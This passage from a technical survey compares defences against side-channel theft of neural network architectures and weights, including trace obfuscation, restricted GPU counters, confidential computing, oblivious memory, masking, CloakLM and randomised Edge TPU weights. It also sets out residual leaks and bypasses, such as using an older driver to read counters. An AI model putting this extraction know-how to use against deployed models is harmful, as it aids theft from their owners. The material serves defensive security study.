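| NeurObfuscator | GTX 1660 and RTX 3090 GPUs | 2% more latency for ResNet-18 | has exact traces and an identical device; trained on undisguised networks |
| ReDLock | RTX 2080 Ti GPU | about twice the latency | has privileged access to the GPU and the obfuscation tool |
| DNN-Alias | RTX 2080 Ti GPU | latency budgets of 20% and 60% | has privileged access to the GPU and the network's inputs and outputs |
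| ObfuNAS | accuracy benchmarks, without hardware traces | 0 to 50% more arithmetic | reads the disguised architecture perfectly |
| NNReArch | PYNQ-Z1 FPGA | 3% or 15% more time | has an electromagnetic probe and knows the accelerator's configuration |

### Attackers who adapt

*AdvProtego*, by Yan, Chang and colleagues, is the most recent defence tested against adaptive attackers. It leaves the network unchanged and runs a separate program beside it to mislead the attacker's sequence predictor. The defender trains their own predictor and calculates which small additions to a trace would cause it to make the most errors, much as attackers calculate adversarial images. The separate program produces those additions by reading and writing dummy data at chosen moments on a GPU, or by making extra calls to the matrix library on a CPU.

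On an RTX 4080, this raised the LER to 1.57 with almost no effect on latency. Random noise under the same limit on data volume gave an LER of less than 0.6, so DeepSniffer's tolerance of random errors doesn't extend to noise designed to mislead it. In tests on an FPGA, the method also worked against four predictors with structures different from the defender's.

Yan and colleagues then let the attacker filter the traces to remove the added activity. Three filters reduced the LER on the GPU to 1.23, 0.96 and 0.89. Yan and colleagues call this improvement marginal, although the best filter removed over 40% of the errors. With the remaining errors, the attacker would still recover a badly wrong architecture.

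The AdvProtego paper doesn't report a test in which the attacker trains a new predictor on protected traces. Retraining is the obvious countermeasure, since NeuroUnlock succeeded by learning from the defender's own tool. The defender calculates one pattern of additions to work across many traces, so an attacker with a copy of AdvProtego might learn to ignore that pattern. So far, the high LER shows only that the defence works against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

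### Little evidence on transformers

No one appears to have published a test of whether splitting layers or adding identity and zero layers hides a transformer's architecture from someone who reads its trace. Ahmadi and colleagues left transformers to future work in 2022. Yan and colleagues did the same for large language models, explaining that most published extraction attacks target image models and that the leakage of large language models is very hard to model. But attacks on transformers already exist. *Energon* reports identifying a language model's family from a GPU's power use and temperature with 95% accuracy.

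Two studies modified transformers in related ways. Mindgard's *Compilation as defense* used TVM to optimise several models, most of them for images but including RoBERTa, a transformer that processes text. This ordinary compiler tuning, without added layers, made DeepSniffer's reconstructions up to about 43% less accurate. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) applied obfuscation to a vision transformer, and found that breaking layers into smaller ones altered the structure most, while inserting extra layers altered it least. But its attacker copies the model from the device and doesn't use a trace.

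Results from image classifiers may not apply to transformers, many of which use GELU or similar functions instead of ReLU. Applying GELU twice gives a different result from applying it once, so adding an identity layer followed by a second GELU would change the network's output. Zhou and colleagues solved this problem for a related function, swish, by following the added layer with a fake swish that performs similar operations but returns its input unchanged.

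Transformers usually repeat the same block many times. If an owner disguised each block differently, an attacker who expected the blocks to be identical could compare them and discard whatever appeared in only a few. Disguising every block the same way would prevent this, but would give the attacker many copies of a single disguise to learn from.

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM protects language models by shuffling the order of the layers in GPU memory and adding traffic to the PCIe link. This makes it harder to infer the model's structure from where its weights are stored. The GPU still runs the layers in their original order, so CloakLM doesn't hide that order from an attacker who can time the kernels.

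## Protecting the hardware and the measurements

Obfuscation leaves the attacker able to take measurements but is meant to make them misleading. Owners and chip makers can also block access to the measurements, stop sharing the hardware that makes them possible, or make the signal independent of the secret. This last option usually adds the most overhead and can make a network several times slower.

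### Restricting the counters

In 2018, any user could read NVIDIA's GPU performance counters, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them to learn about another program's neural network. NVIDIA responded by letting only administrators read the counters by default, starting with driver versions 418.43 for Linux and 419.17 for Windows, as its developer help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* describes. An attacker needs local access to the machine, according to NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2018-6260*, and another tenant on a shared GPU has that access.

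The restriction stops an ordinary user from running InferNet or the counter-based version of MoEcho. It doesn't stop an attacker with administrator rights or the time-slice attack, which needs only a clock. Mohammadi and colleagues note that Leaky DNN took its readings through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling library. The attacker in Leaky DNN got around the restriction by using an older driver, so it protects tenants only where customers can't choose their own driver.

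Administrators can also restore access to the counters. Starting with driver R610, they can grant it to individual users or groups, and can limit a user to profiling their own programs instead of the whole GPU. This narrower permission may still be risky on a shared GPU, because the 2018 attacker needed only the counters for their own kernels.

RAPL, the energy counter that DeepTheft used, had similar problems. Intel's security advisory *2020.2 IPU* (2020) lists two flaws. The Linux driver didn't properly control access to the counter, and the readings could disclose information. Intel released updates for the driver and for microcode, the processor's internal software. As a temporary measure, Red Hat's *CVE-2020-8694* suggests letting only administrators read the counter.

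That permission change stops an ordinary program from using the counter, but it doesn't protect an enclave from the machine's administrator, so Intel obscures the readings when SGX is on.

Permissions do not stop an attacker from taking measurements with a probe or an antenna. Mohammadi and colleagues list metal shielding and electrical filters as defences against such measurements. Both add little delay, but they make the hardware larger and more expensive.

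### Sharing less hardware

A network's owner can rent a whole GPU instead of part of one. In GPU pass-through, the cloud operator assigns the entire GPU to one virtual machine. Other customers then can't run programs on it, which rules out attacks that use time slices, MPS or MIG partitions. However, the owner pays for any capacity the network doesn't use.

A dedicated GPU still shares a server with other hardware. Jain and colleagues cite attacks that send traffic over shared PCIe links and measure the delays, which can reveal a model's size or architecture. They also cite timing attacks over NVLink. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between GPUs that share the host computer's memory.

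MIG partitions separate workloads less strongly than dedicated GPUs do. *Veiled Pathways* presents side channels that cross these partitions and can be exploited without administrator rights, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues found others in the GH200's page counters and driver.

On a CPU, an operator can divide the last-level cache among customers so an attacker can't evict the victim's data. Mohammadi and colleagues describe this as a defence against Prime+Probe. Each customer gets less cache, which can slow their programs. Another option is to keep changing which addresses map to which cache sets, so the attacker can't learn where to look.

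### GPU confidential computing

Confidential computing combines a dedicated GPU with encryption and access controls, and is meant to protect customers even from the cloud operator. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's version. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV protects from the host's operating system. The GPU and its driver first agree on secret keys. The customer's software must then check a signed report that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware before it can run programs on the GPU.

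The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. A counter changes the encryption for every message, so two identical messages look different on the PCIe link. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link itself and avoid the bounce buffer if the CPU supports this.

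The GPU must decrypt the weights before it can multiply them, so they sit unencrypted in its memory. A hardware firewall stops the host from reading that memory and most of the GPU's control registers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. In normal operation, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. With confidential computing on, only 1,042 (0.02%) did. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of the remaining registers contain.

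NVIDIA's white paper puts "software attacks" and "basic physical attacks" within the scope of this protection, along with attempts to replay old messages or install old software. The protection also protects against an analyser on the PCIe link, so it blocks the Hermes attack. The white paper excludes "denial of service attacks" and "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues describe one example of a sophisticated attack, which is opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory.

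The white paper also warns that performance counters "could be used to infer the behavior of the device". The GPU disables them in full confidential mode but leaves them available in a separate mode for developers. Apart from the counters, the white paper's discussion of side channels covers only remote management and a debugging port. It doesn't mention timing, power draw or electromagnetic emissions, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA would count measuring emissions with an antenna near the GPU as a basic or a sophisticated attack.

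NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the slowdown for a 397-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 on B300 GPUs. In 14 tests with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. The loss was greater than 2% in 12 of the tests, although NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting each kernel launch, so giving the GPU more work per launch reduces it. The tests used software with several changes made to reduce the slowdown, which may partly explain why it was smaller than the 10 to 20% extra delay that Jain and colleagues cite from earlier studies.

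### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides what a message contains, but an observer may still learn where it goes, how long it is and when it was sent. A memory chip needs an address to locate the requested data. The encrypted version of a message is about as long as the original unless the sender adds padding. In the earlier example of two convolutional layers that DeepSniffer couldn't tell apart, the weights take up 147,456 bytes in one layer and 589,824 in the other. Encrypting each layer's weights separately wouldn't hide this difference in size.

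Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on a chip that keeps all its data encrypted in memory. A layer writes its output to addresses that the next layer reads from, which shows where one layer ends and the next begins. The attacker narrowed the possible architectures for AlexNet to 24 using the sizes of these memory regions and the time each layer took.

The same attack also recovered information about the weights, because the chip saved time by not storing outputs that were zero. The number of writes therefore showed how many outputs were non-zero. For a neuron with one weight *w* and a bias *b*, the attacker varies the input to find the value *x*₀ at which the neuron's output becomes zero. At that point,

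*w*·*x*₀ + *b* = 0, so *w*/*b* = −1/*x*₀

If *w* is 2 and *b* is 0.72, the change happens at −0.36, which gives the correct ratio of about 2.78 without decrypting anything.

Gu and colleagues looked for similar leaks in NVIDIA's confidential computing. The driver sends commands to a control processor on the GPU through a queue in shared memory. It encrypts the commands but not the data that organises the queue, so someone who controls the host can see when the driver issues a command and when the GPU answers. The attacker could also alter the queue data to repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this data too.

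They also timed 4,394 memory transfers that went through the control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar amounts of time, but 4,096-byte transfers took much longer, so timing may reveal a transfer's size. They suggest making all transfers take the same amount of time or adding random delays.

These leaks concern how the driver manages the GPU, and Gu and colleagues didn't try to identify a network from them. They couldn't determine how well the main traffic of weights and kernels is protected, because the software that sends it is closed-source. The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

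### Hiding memory addresses

Oblivious memory makes the addresses a program accesses independent of the data it needs. The simplest method is to read every item whenever the program needs one. More practical designs store encrypted items in a tree and assign each item to a random path through it. To fetch an item, the program reads the whole path, assigns the item to a new random path, then re-encrypts what it read and writes it back. If the program fetches the same item twice, an observer sees two unrelated paths.

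Oblivious memory would stop DeepSniffer from finding the connections between layers, but it can recover the layer sequence from running times and data volumes alone. If oblivious memory multiplies all traffic by the same factor, a layer that moves twice as much data as another will still do so. The owner would also have to hide the amount of traffic.

In 2019, Hu and colleagues cited an overhead of up to ten times the normal memory bandwidth. The 2024 DeepCache simulations needed at least six times as many cache accesses, but they were of a CPU, and there seems to be no newer figure for GPUs. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a language model generates text, so a model that generates 100 tokens per second might generate only about 10 with ten times the memory traffic.

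Protecting only the accesses that depend on the user's text would add less overhead. For instance, a program could hide which row of a language model's embedding table it needs by reading the whole table. In the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the table takes up about 525 MB at 16 bits per number. Reading all of it for every token would add roughly a quarter to the 2 GB or so of weights the program already reads.

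### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM adds much less overhead than oblivious memory because it scrambles the layout of the weights when the model loads, and only occasionally after that, if at all. It loads the layers in random order and scatters their data across GPU memory in 2 MB pages. The GPU's address tables record where each page is, so the model runs as usual. CloakLM also fills unused capacity on the PCIe link with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy the GPU's memory over the link.

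Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against an attacker who copies the GPU's memory from another computer. The attacker knows the architecture and one correct answer from the model, and tries different arrangements of the copied pages until one gives that answer. Without CloakLM, the pages of each layer lie next to each other, and the attacker rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the attacker failed to rebuild even a 64 MB model in the same time, because its 32 pages can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways.

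In the emulated version of the Hermes attack, scrambling the layers reduced the accuracy of the stolen classifier from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between its two classes. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

CloakLM didn't measurably slow down the models' answers, but it added 9.1 to 35.5 seconds to loading time, depending on the model. Scattering the pages took about another 1.5 seconds per GPU. Repeating the scattering every 1,000 to 1,500 steps had little effect on performance, but more frequent scattering slowed the model down.

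An attacker could do better than trying every order, however, because the pages remain readable. If the owner has adapted a public model, an attacker could compare each stolen page with the public weights to find where it belongs. Jain and colleagues didn't test this. They aim to make theft harder and don't claim to make it impossible.

CloakLM also assumes that the owner can trust the host's operating system and drivers. Jain and colleagues exclude attacks that use timing, caches, power draw or switching between programs.

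### Splitting values into random shares

Masking hides the numbers inside a calculation from attackers who measure power use or electromagnetic emissions. It adds random numbers to the real ones, so an attacker who uses correlation power analysis can no longer predict which bits will flip.

For an input *x*, the chip chooses a random number *r* and splits *x* into two shares:

*x* = (*x* − *r*) + *r*

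A linear layer can process the shares separately. With a weight *w* and a bias *b*, the chip calculates *w*(*x* − *r*) + *b* for one share and *w*·*r* for the other. Adding the results gives

*w*(*x* − *r*) + *b* + *w*·*r* = *w*·*x* + *b*

Suppose *x* is 7, *r* is 12, *w* is 3 and *b* is 0. The shares are −5 and 12. The layer turns them into −15 and 36, which add up to 21, or 3 × 7. The chip uses a new *r* for each run. If its numbers wrap around at a fixed size, each share on its own is equally likely to have any value, so it reveals nothing about *x*.

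ReLU is harder because the chip can't apply it to each share separately. In the example, ReLU turns −5 into 0 and leaves 12 unchanged, so the shares would add up to 12 instead of 7. The sign of *x* depends on both shares, but the chip has to work it out without adding them, because that would put *x* back into the circuit, where an attacker could measure it. One method, Boolean masking, splits each bit into shares and uses special circuits to process them.

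Masking is difficult to add to an existing chip. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues explain in *No TPU Left Behind* (2026) that masking a network efficiently requires custom circuits, which general-purpose accelerators don't have.

The overhead also rises quickly with the number of shares. If the chip splits both the weight and the input into two shares, it has to calculate four products instead of one. With three shares each, which also protects against attackers who combine measurements of two shares, it has to calculate nine. *Double Strike* (2026) describes this approach as provably secure, but with a quadratic increase in overhead.

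Some defences with lower overhead use randomness without such a proof. For example, MACPruning randomly skips some input pixels and the multiplications that depend on them. *Double Strike* presents an attack that breaks this kind of defence. Masking doesn't hide a model's architecture, because the chip still runs the same layers in the same order.

### Random weights on an Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues, who had earlier extracted architectures from Google's Edge TPU, developed a defence for the weights of models running on it that needs no new hardware. The owner trains several versions of each layer's weights rather than masking them, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every input. A network with 10 layers and two versions of each has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and training ensures that they all work about equally well. Training also makes the versions of each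 layer differ, because similar weights would produce similar signals.

The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction such as "if the random number is 2, use the second version". The program therefore multiplies the version it wants by 1 and the others by 0, then adds them up. For versions X, Y and Z, it selects Y by calculating

0·X + 1·Y + 0·Z = Y

This doesn't work for the weights of a convolution, because the chip's compiler requires them to be fixed in advance. Instead, the chip has to run the convolution with every version of the weights, in random order, and keep only one of the results.

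| Network | Versions per protected layer | Inference time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 to 8 | 3.4 to 5.6 times as long | −1.3 to +0.6 percentage points |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 2 | 2.6 times as long | −0.5 points |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 3.2 times as long | −0.3 points |

To measure the leakage, Kurian and colleagues compared traces of runs on one fixed input with traces of runs on random inputs. The score is

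*t* = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/*N*_f + σ_r²/*N*_r)

where μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and *N* the number of traces, for the fixed (*f*) and random (*r*) inputs. By convention, a score above 4.5 indicates a leak. Choosing weights at random increases the variance, which lowers the score.

With two versions of each layer and 100,000 traces, the peak score for the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101. The first layer's score hardly changed, from 155 to 152, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage from the input, which the defence doesn't hide. With eight versions trained to be very different, most of the second layer's signal fell below 4.5, but the first layer still peaked at 42.

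That last test used only 20,000 traces. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so 4.5 would rise to about 32 with a million. Horvath and colleagues used up to 20 million against NVIDIA's chips. The attacker also doesn't need a particular version of the weights, because any combination of layer versions gives a working network. An attacker who could sort the traces by version would need to recover only one version of each layer. Kurian and colleagues measured the leakage but didn't try to extract the weights from a protected network.

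### Which attackers each defence covers

None of these defences stops a customer who only sends queries, because the service must reply and the customer can time the replies. The table shows how the defences apply to the other three attacker positions.

| Defence | Attackers it covers | What remains exposed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted GPU counters | unprivileged co-located programs | timing measured with an ordinary clock | no figure |
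| Restricted and obscured Intel power counter | unprivileged programs; the host's operating system when the victim is in an SGX enclave | signals from a physical probe | no figure |
| Dedicated GPU | programs that would otherwise run on the same GPU | shared host memory, PCIe and NVLink | unused capacity; no figure |
| MIG partitions | some co-located programs | the driver and other shared resources | no figure |
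| GPU confidential computing | the host's operating system; physical access to the PCIe link | some command data, sizes and timing; electromagnetic emissions | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput, according to NVIDIA |
| Oblivious memory | physical access to the memory bus; programs that observe caches | running time and total traffic | up to 10 times the bandwidth (2019); at least 6 times the cache accesses in a CPU simulation |
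| Masking | physical access, for power and electromagnetic measurements | the architecture | grows with the square of the number of shares |
| Random weight versions | physical access, for the same measurements, but only in part | the architecture and much of the first layer's signal | 2.6 to 5.6 times the inference time, as measured by Kurian and colleagues |
| CloakLM | physical access to the PCIe link; other computers that copy GPU memory | timing, caches and power; a dishonest host | loading 9.1 to 35.5 seconds slower, according to Jain and colleagues |
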